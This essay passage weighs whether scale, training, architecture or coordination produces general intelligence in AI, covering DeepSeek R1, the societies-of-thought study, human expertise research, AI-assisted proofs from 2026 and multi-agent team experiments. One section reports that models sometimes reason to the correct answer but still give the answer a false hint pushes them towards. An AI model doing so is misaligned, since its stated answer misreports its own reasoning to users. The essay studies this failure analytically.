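$$L(D) = A\,D^{-b} + C,$$

where $D$ is the amount of computing, $b$ is how quickly the loss falls, and $C$ is a floor that no amount of further computing would get below. When the researchers kept the models at one size and added data, the Transformer and the hybrids had nearly the same floor. The Transformer was slower to approach it but should eventually catch up. When model size and data grew together, the Transformer had the highest floor of the designs, at 0.64. If that held, a Transformer would never fully catch up, however large it became. However, the largest models in this experiment had 3.4 billion parameters, and a floor is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers trained.

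*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) also reports that hybrids match or beat the standard Transformer on a range of tasks. Even keeping size equal in such comparisons requires some judgement. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives the layers of three compressed designs the same number of parameters, but one design uses a third of them to move information between tokens, while the other two use half.

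Among modern designs, architecture matters noticeably but not enormously. The differences look modest partly because the designs being compared have all been refined through years of trial and error. Few researchers would spend millions of dollars on a scaling curve for a design that obviously fails.

### Two models with 671 billion parameters

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, have the same size and architecture but were trained differently. Both have 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. Both started from V3-Base, a network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 then learned from examples of good answers, while R1 also went through extensive reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

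The cleanest test is an intermediate model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for separating the reasoning from the final result, but not for how the reasoning went. Each reward $r_i$ then became an advantage:

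$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, for simplicity, the reward depends only on correctness. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the model always or never solves a question, every answer has an advantage of zero and the question has no effect.

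During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its number of parameters stayed the same. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and increasingly included checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in this reasoning at one point in training.

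The model was also doing more computing, as believers in scale can reasonably point out, because each extra token takes another pass through the network. DeepSeek's account supports their point. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. But extra tokens help only if later ones make good use of earlier ones. V3-Base had the same network and could have produced long texts too, but it did not regularly use the length to find and correct its mistakes.

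### A society of thought

In January 2026, Kim, Lai and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago proposed a more specific explanation in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They argue that R1 and similar models reason better because their written reasoning simulates a conversation between different perspectives. The team gave 8,262 problems to R1 and V3, to a smaller pair made by Alibaba (QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen-2.5-32B), and to two other ordinary models.

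Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in the reasoning: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts of perspective, and reconciliation of conflicting views. It also counted roles from a scheme that psychologists use to study human groups, such as asking for an opinion or disagreeing. Longer texts contain more of both, so the researchers compared models on the same problem and adjusted for length. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the reasoning model was to show each behaviour or role more than once.

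| Behaviour or role | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | – | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |
| Asking for information, opinions or suggestions | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Negative roles, such as disagreeing | 16.2 | 45.0 |
| Positive roles, such as agreeing | 27.8 | 31.2 |

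The four ordinary models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, all showed little conversational behaviour. Further training made a big difference to this behaviour, while an 84-fold increase in size made no consistent difference. This may be the study's most useful result for the dispute about size.

R1 also used these behaviours more on harder problems. The judge model estimated how many perspectives each text contained. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent essay, gives the averages as about 2.9 for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the others, based on reading a chart. The perspectives in R1's reasoning differed more in apparent expertise and in most personality traits.

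These results don't show that the conversation improves accuracy, so Kim and colleagues also altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They used a tool that separates this activity into 32,768 features. One feature is active on words like "Oh!", usually in conversations, and seems to represent surprise or realization. The researchers amplified it at every token while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours increased. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

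The last experiment used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Correct Countdown answers made up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting made up 10%. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions followed by answers and conflicts between perspectives became more frequent, although neither was directly rewarded. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model was contrasting perspectives more than combining them.

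Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained one copy of this model on dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown problems together, and another on monologues with solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue copy had reached about 38% and the monologue copy 28%, while a copy without the earlier training had reached 6%. The gap between dialogue and monologue was wider with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After 150 steps, the dialogue version had reached 40% and the monologue version about 18%.

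### Dialogue or ordinary checking?

A simpler explanation is that these models have learned to check their work and try again, which one person can do alone. The definitions make this hard to distinguish from simulating several people. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and any move to a different approach can count as a shift of perspective. A student who notices a mistake, crosses it out and considers starting from the other end would score on several of the measures without simulating anyone else.

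Kim and colleagues counted checking and backtracking separately. Amplifying the surprise feature added nearly six checks and about one instance of backtracking to the average solution. In their statistical model, most of the gain in accuracy was a direct effect of the feature, and less than a quarter came through checking and similar strategies. This seems to count against the simpler explanation. But if a judge model counts checks imperfectly, some of the benefit of checking will look like a direct effect, so the true share that came through these strategies is probably higher.

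In a control experiment, the researchers also amplified random features, and those associated with conversation improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than the rest. They set the strength of amplification differently in this test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 4 points is far below the 28 that the surprise feature added. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the surprise feature, which may simply prompt the model to reconsider. *a closer look* also notes that some unknown process inside the model could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

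The comparison of dialogues with monologues has a similar weakness. Both sets of examples solved the same problems correctly, but in the published samples, the characters in the dialogue make a false start and correct it, while the monologue goes straight to the answer. The dialogue copy may have learned faster because it had seen mistakes corrected. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had already found a similar effect with the same game and the same two families of small models. Examples of checking and backtracking helped a Llama model learn, even when the answers in the examples were wrong. A monologue that included corrected mistakes would have been a better control for Kim and colleagues' experiment.

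The advantage of dialogue was also temporary in one of the two models. According to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, the two Qwen copies ended up almost equally accurate, and only the Llama copies still differed in accuracy. The abstract of the conference version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* no longer mentions monologues, and claims only that conversational examples speed up learning compared with no examples.

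Using a language model as the judge raises another doubt. The judge's counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater and very well with a second model's. To test whether the judge could tell voices apart, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates, and it estimated the number of speakers accurately. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether the judge would wrongly count several voices in one person thinking aloud, which is the mistake that matters here. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects more generally that people have read too much human thinking into such outputs.

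R1 also learned some of its conversational style from reasoning rewritten for its training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and R1 learned from the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make R1 pleasant to use, and warns that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. This training qualifies a statement in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with the study, that nobody trained these models to produce societies of thought. The study used a later version of R1, which presumably inherited some of this style.

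The conversational examples did not obviously make R1 better at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME just after training on those examples, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. After more training, the final R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. Counting conversational behaviours in R1-Zero's reasoning would be a good test, since it reasons about as well as R1 and was not trained on the rewritten examples.

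The study makes a strong case that training changes how a model organizes its reasoning, and a weaker one that the organization has to be social. The small Qwen model developed some conversational habits without any examples of dialogue, but ordinary checking could explain most of the gain. Either way, later steps of a solution respond to and correct earlier ones, and the model learned to do this without added parameters.

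### Does coordination need its own layer?

Chang, who wants engineers to add a coordinating layer on top of language models, would say that R1 only imitates coordination. His evidence is that some failures persist or get worse as models improve. One test added a false hint to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, GPT-4o followed it 4.2% of the time, and GPT-5.1 followed it 11.4% of the time. In some of these failures, the model's reasoning reached the correct answer and identified the hint as wrong, but its final answer still followed the hint.

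Chang's remedy is a separate judge that checks the model's reasoning against its answer, without access to the correct answer, and makes the model try again if the two conflict. With this system, GPT-5.1 stopped adopting false hints and still accepted 88% of valid ones. Chang reports testing 100 problems, but 11.4% can't be a share of 100 single answers, so it must come from repeated runs or a different total. He also doesn't report how many valid hints GPT-5.1 accepted without the judge, so the system may have made it reject more of them.

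He explains such effects with a score for how strongly a prompt steers a model towards a rule:

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k.$$

Here $\rho_d$ is how strongly the model's learned patterns support the prompt, $d_r$ is how much the result changes when the prompt is reworded, and the last term is a penalty that rises with the number of examples, $k$. The model follows whichever rule has the highest score. In one demonstration, two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition were enough to make every leading model Chang tested answer 11 to "8 − 3". He admits that the theory describes such switches better than it predicts them.

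Leading models scored at least 96% on a measure Chang calls Safety when questions about cause and effect concerned which things tend to occur together. On counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. Chang's clearest prediction is that neither scaling nor reinforcement learning on reasoning will bring scores on the two kinds of question within 10 points of each other unless engineers add a coordination layer. He says his central claim would be false if a model closed the gap that far without one.

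R1-Zero is a problem for the broader version of Chang's view. It learned to check its work from a reward for correct answers, and its score on hard mathematics rose fivefold. Even if this checking is only an imitation, it finds real errors. But the reward covered problems with definite answers and no misleading hints, so it did little to train the model to resist social pressure. The failures Chang describes may therefore reflect a gap in the training rather than a limit on what training can teach. Engineers could test this by rewarding a model for giving the answer that its own reasoning supports and seeing whether the failures disappear.

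Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, but the success of these models doesn't settle the question, because companies often run them as agents with tools, saved notes and repeated checks. These aids form a coordination layer of roughly the kind Chang recommends. To test his prediction, researchers would have to give the newest models the counterfactual questions without these aids, then add the aids back one at a time. The boundary between the model and the layer is also less sharp than his argument suggests. Chang describes deliberate reasoning as emerging from coordinated language models, so his layer consists largely of the same kind of network, arranged in a loop that a person designed.

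## Human experts and the case for many separate skills

If general intelligence were a very large collection of narrow skills, Chang's coordinating layer would be unnecessary. A system could have one skill for diagnosing eye disease, another for reading contracts and a million more, with hardly any connection between them. Two recent papers disagree about whether such a collection would be intelligent, and much of their disagreement is about how human experts think.

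### More with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a collection of separate skills would not amount to intelligence. A calculator contains several efficient methods for arithmetic and easily beats people at it, but it can't notice that two of its methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. They write that a gifted mathematician is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is often rather bad at calculating.

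For them, intelligence means doing "more with less", which is to solve many problems by reusing a few compact ideas. Their example is the inverse square law. Light from a lamp spreads out over a sphere, and a sphere of radius $r$ has an area of $4\pi r^2$, so a lamp of power $P$ has an intensity at that distance of

$$I = \frac{P}{4\pi r^2}.$$

Light from a lamp spreads over four times the area at twice the distance, so it is a quarter as intense. Gravity, the force between electric charges and the intensity of sound all weaken with distance in the same way, so a person who understands this rule for light already knows much of what they need to understand the others.

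Krakauer and colleagues call this emergent intelligence, and distinguish it from emergent capability, which concerns particular tasks. In one well-known case, a language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Many researchers call such a jump emergent, but Krakauer and colleagues reply that a program can also fail completely until its last part is in place. They want evidence that the network has formed a simpler internal description and uses it, much as an engineer predicts the flow of water from its pressure and volume without tracking individual molecules.

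They think a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello comes closer, because it formed an internal picture of the board. But another study found that this picture amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", so the dispute about separate skills also applies to a single network.

Their standard is stricter than the ability to solve many kinds of problems, because it also requires speed and low energy use. A machine that could solve any problem but needed enormous amounts of time or energy would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense but fail their test. Compact ideas matter for the ordinary sense too. The law of falling bodies, for example, gives the time a stone takes to fall from any height, including heights missing from a table of measured times.

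### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He proposes that general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialized modules with only "tenuous bridges" between them. He argues that if people count as intelligent and their expertise is mostly narrow, a machine with the same structure should count too.

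Part of his evidence is a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it have mines that explode if a large army passes over them. He splits his army into small groups, which arrive together along different roads. Gick and Holyoak then asked participants how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

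When the story was part of a memory task and nobody said it might be relevant, 3 of 15 people (20%) found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy unprompted. In another experiment without a hint, 35–43% succeeded. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone succeeded in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

Sometimes even a detailed hint isn't enough. Students in a 1991 study learned a method based on the lowest common multiple from a problem about garden plants, then had to use it to arrange the members of a band. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when experimenters told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

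Experts do not seem to transfer their skills much better. Kilov cites a 1973 chess study by William Chase and Herbert Simon. Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than weaker players do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole operations were not correlated with their years of practice or with the number of such operations they had completed. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted the scores. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded drawing. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adjusting.

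Kilov accepts that scientists sometimes unify several fields with one idea. But he thinks experts usually look flexible because they have met so many variations that few problems are new to them. He explains creative breakthroughs as a kind of evolution, in which people produce many ideas without knowing which are good and keep the few that work. On this view, a scientist with several breakthroughs may just be lucky. He compares such scientists to the people who get at least 15 heads when ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times. He says about ten people would do this, but the expected number is about 207, so luck alone would produce more apparent geniuses than he supposes. But the comparison assumes that everyone has the same chance of success, so it doesn't show that scientists are like coin-tossers.

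### What the hint shows

The effect of the hint is a problem for Kilov's argument. The hint didn't mention tumours or rays, and only told people to use something they had already read. Most of them could then apply a military plan to a medical problem. If the two kinds of knowledge had been separate, the hint should have helped very little. People mainly hadn't thought to use the story. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the groups were small, the experiments differed, and Kilov doesn't report how many people solve the problem without any story.

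The band problem supports him better, because a third to a half of those students failed even though they knew which method to use. Applying an idea in a new setting evidently takes some knowledge of that setting. But the idea can still be shared across settings. A physicist who applies the inverse square law to sound, for example, also has to know something about sound.

The chess result is consistent with both views. A player who knows the game can remember a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one familiar group instead of four or five separate pieces. This is a form of compression, and it fails on random positions because, like records of coin tosses, they have no pattern to compress. Kilov's better point is that these groups are useful only for chess.

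The studies of surgeons and radiologists have a different limitation, which is that they compare experts with other people, who are already intelligent. Everyone who looked for Waldo could understand an unfamiliar instruction and search an unfamiliar picture, so the experiment measured only what years of radiology added to those abilities. Brain scans of healthy people have the same limitation. The surgeons could also learn to use the simulator. Whatever lets one person become good at surgery, then at a simulator, and perhaps later at bridge, is not itself one of the separate skills. The correlations behind *g* do not confirm this, because Thomson used dice to produce similar correlations from independent parts.

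### Choosing the right skill

An archipelago also needs some way to choose a skill when a new problem arrives, and Kilov doesn't describe one. Chess experiments he cites show why this matters. Players solved four puzzles that began with the same pattern, then a fifth that began the same way but had a better solution. Experts reused the familiar method and overlooked the better one, while less experienced players found it. The experts almost certainly had the skill to find it too, but they had chosen another skill first.

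A system that could recognize a correct answer might do without a good way of choosing and simply try every module. With a million modules, a problem that requires one skill would take at most a million attempts. But a problem that requires three skills in the right order has

$$(10^6)^3 = 10^{18}$$

possible sequences, and at a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 32 years. Each module would also have to produce something that the next could use. Suppose that a factory worker loses some of her sight and wants to know whether she can claim compensation. An excellent module for eye disease and an excellent module for employment law can't help her much unless the second can read the first one's diagnosis. Kilov's islands explicitly have no shared way of representing things.

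An engineer could add a selector, a common format and a way to check answers, but the skills would then no longer be unconnected, even if the system still had no grand unifying ideas. Kilov could therefore be right that general intelligence doesn't require anything as elegant as the inverse square law, but his evidence doesn't show that it is possible without coordination. Even his account of creativity relies on one general method, producing many ideas and keeping the good ones, which works in any field where somebody can judge the results.

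Kilov's example of Garry Kasparov has a similar problem. In 1998, Kasparov played a match in which both players could use a computer, and drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance had rested mostly on recognizing patterns and calculating quickly. But the computers took over the calculation, which is a general way of looking ahead rather than a store of separate patterns, and six games is a small sample.

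### Seventeen million lines

Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown emergent intelligence in a language model. Since then, AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, the field they used to illustrate what intelligence is. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It says that all the important zeros of a certain function, which together determine where the primes are, lie on one line. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces.

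The results did not require a proof of that length. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readers and one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The compact version proves the same results and is less than half of one percent as long as the original.

The way they shortened the proof is relevant to Kilov's islands. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed, many of which Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorem never used, but this saved only about 8%. Sernau instead unfolded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old boundaries between files, and packed it up again. Someone looking at one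 file at a time would therefore have missed much of the waste. Some parts also needed new arguments. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge had admitted his code was "full of garbage".

The length of a proof also depends on how much the writer can take for granted. Claude translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean (TechRadar, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Wiles could rely on centuries of published mathematics, but Claude had to build much of it in Lean first. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a paper by Claude that settles another old question, the invariant subspace problem, in five pages (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Go Check Yourself counted 3,753 lines in the Lean version of that proof (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).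 This became 7.3 million lines when the auditors exported it, together with the library results it uses, for other programs to check.

| Result | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | first Lean version | 17 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | compact Lean version | 76,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles's proof | 129 pages |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean version | 13 million lines |
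| Invariant subspace problem | Claude's paper | 5 pages |
| Invariant subspace problem | Lean version | 3,753 lines |
| Invariant subspace problem | Lean version exported for checking | 7.3 million lines |

A long proof therefore doesn't show that its ideas are complicated. It only sets an upper limit on how long the shortest version can be. Even the shortest description would be a poor measure of ideas, because a program of a few lines can find a proof of any provable theorem by going through all possible Lean texts in order of length and stopping at the first that proves the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, no computer could ever finish running that program. A good idea is valuable because it makes most of the search unnecessary.

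### An idea borrowed from polynomials

The ideas in the Riemann proof are more informative than its length. Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution many times over. The polynomial $(x-2)^3$, for example, is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats. If there are $N$ solutions and each is a zero at least $m$ times over, then

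$$N \times m \le d, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero 50 times over at each solution shows that there are at most 20 solutions.

Differentiating a polynomial can reveal its repeated zeros, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In the announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with working out that the chain's length should be about the square root of the size of the numbers under study. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. One central step constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size, which resembles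 Stepanov's inequality.

This is the kind of reuse that Krakauer and colleagues admire. The method also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis, and the company Axiom Math has extended it to further functions, assuming three other results. It is less clear how much of the analogy came from Claude. Alpöge writes that he guided them to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me" only near the end. Another of Krakauer and colleagues' criteria is that people can pass on an intelligent solution in a few words, and the proof did badly on this at first. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt thought the proof was very likely correct but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein's fuller account ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete in late November.

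In 2025, GPT-5 also solved an open problem with techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than the usual one, according to the mathematician Johannes Schmitt in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. All of these transfers stayed within mathematics, so they are weaker evidence about transfer between fields such as warfare and medicine.

### Five pages, or 216 characters

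When a globe spins, its axis stays in place and the plane of its equator turns into itself, so mathematicians call both of them invariant subspaces of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

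Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite-dimensional spaces and transformations that reduce everything to zero if repeated often enough. For example, one such transformation moves each number in a list one place to the right, so (5, 2, 7) becomes (0, 5, 2), then (0, 0, 5), then (0, 0, 0). Claude linked larger and larger blocks of this general kind, with small adjustments that let the sequence approach a single transformation of the infinite space.

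In 1987, the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo needed about 100 pages for a counterexample in a broader class of spaces. That was a different problem, so the comparison is loose, but five pages that use mostly familiar parts do suggest a compact idea. Brevity alone proves little, though. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'* discusses a 13-page paper that Enflo posted in 2023, which argued that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes. Claude's counterexample shows that this was wrong.

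A short counterexample can also come from a long search. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which said that polynomial formulas of a certain type can always be reversed. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), and gives the same output for three different inputs. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not surprised. He points out in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. The invariant subspace counterexample is harder to explain in this way, because a computer can't test an infinite-dimensional transformation against every possible subspace, so somebody has to find a reason why none of them works.

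Anthropic describes in more detail how a model searches in its account of a result from August 2026. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked again, and over a day and a half it directed about 60 subagents, which tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's work. They raised the share of the zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

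The first attempt looks like Kilov's trial and error, except that nothing happened to work. The second succeeded by combining recent results from two separate papers or groups of papers with a paper from 2000. The write-up, Claude (2026), also lists a law from linear algebra among its key words. The central step is an inequality that Anthropic can describe in a few sentences, but finding it took 31 million tokens of output. Krakauer and colleagues expect intelligence to combine compact ideas with little effort, but here a model needed a great deal of effort to find one.

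## Teams of AI agents with and without coordination

The simplest way to put more effort into a problem is to run many copies of a model on it. Copies that never communicate form an aggregate, so their results show how much unrelated processes can achieve. Suppose each copy has a probability $p$ of solving the problem, and one copy's success doesn't depend on another's. The probability that at least one of $k$ copies succeeds is then

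$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem one time in ten fails with probability 0.9, so twenty copies all fail with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. At least one copy succeeds 88% of the time, and with 44 copies that rises to 99%.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize the right answer. If each of twenty answers has a 10% chance of being right, a person who picks one at random still has only a 10% chance. A computer can check a proof in Lean or run a program against its tests, so repeated attempts work well for those tasks. They are much less useful for business plans, which may take years to succeed or fail.

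Copies of one model also have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine. Twenty copies would then still solve 10% of the problems. Even independent attempts are unlikely to succeed when each has a tiny chance. For example, if each of the 650 ideas that Claude first tried on the Riemann hypothesis had a one in ten thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was only about 6%.

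### Voting and debate

When nobody can check the answers, the copies can vote. With five copies and a yes-or-no question, the probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

If five copies of an agent vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. More voters make both effects stronger. With 101 copies, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right about 2% of the time in the second.

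Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because wrong votes may be split among several of them. A correct answer with 40% of the votes will win if the other 60% are spread over a dozen mistakes, but it will lose if more than 40% of the copies choose the same tempting wrong answer.

Voting takes hardly any coordination, since the copies work alone and a program counts their answers. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method where one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. The benefit of debate depended heavily on the task and the settings.

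One possible reason is that debate makes the votes less independent. If four agents adopt a fifth agent's confident mistake, the vote is unanimous but reflects only one agent's judgment.

Voting is also easier to apply to a short question than to a long task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, teams improved steadily as they grew, reaching 89% with five agents. But an agent that browses websites or edits files changes its own situation at every step. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the agents' views of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. By then the agents are no longer answering quite the same question, so it isn't obvious what they should vote on.

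### The same models in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared teams on these longer tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 configurations. The simplest arrangement was a single agent. In an independent team, several agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. A centralized team had an orchestrator, which split the task, assigned the pieces and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the agents message one another.

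All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. This comes close to testing the loose-specialists view, except that the agents were copies of one model rather than specialists. The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much higher or lower each team's rate was in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
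|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | – | −19.2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks resembled the work of a junior analyst. A single agent searched for news about a merger, looked briefly at the company's filings, and then went from source to source without covering enough of them. An orchestrator could give the regulatory news to one agent, the filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combine what they found. With an orchestrator, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

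But independent agents got about 70% of that improvement without exchanging messages. Most of the benefit on the financial tasks seems to have come from covering more material, which unconnected processes can do. Coordination added a smaller but useful amount.

The planning tasks had the opposite structure. To craft a diorite wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The first two jobs used part of the budget and saved no time.

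A simple limit explains much of the contrast. Suppose a task takes $W$ steps in total, and its longest chain of steps that must follow one another has length $L$. A team of $n$ agents that each do one step at a time needs at least

$$\max\left(\frac{W}{n},\,L\right)$$

rounds to finish. If a task has 1,000 steps and its longest chain has 50, ten agents need at least 100 rounds and twenty agents at least 50, but a thousand agents can't go below 50 either. The wall is one chain of three steps, so extra agents could not speed it up even if their messages cost nothing.

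### What coordination repaired

Averaged over all six sets of tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time. Decentralized teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, centralized teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. Coordinated teams were much better than independent ones, but no better on average than a single agent.

A single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, so each step can draw on everything before it. A team has to compress that history into messages, which always leave something out. In this respect a single agent is more integrated than any of the teams, and coordination mainly made up for what was lost by splitting the work. It helped beyond that only when the task already divided into separate parts.

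Independent teams were also handicapped by the program that joined their outputs. It did not compare the outputs or take a vote, so contradictory answers could end up side by side. The study therefore doesn't show how coordinated teams compare with independent teams whose answers are combined by a well-run vote.

The teams and single agents weren't perfectly matched in computing power either. They used equal numbers of reasoning tokens, but by Kim and colleagues' efficiency figures, a centralized team used about three times as many tokens per success as a single agent. If the extra tokens were mostly messages, the teams used more computation in total and still performed only as well as single agents.

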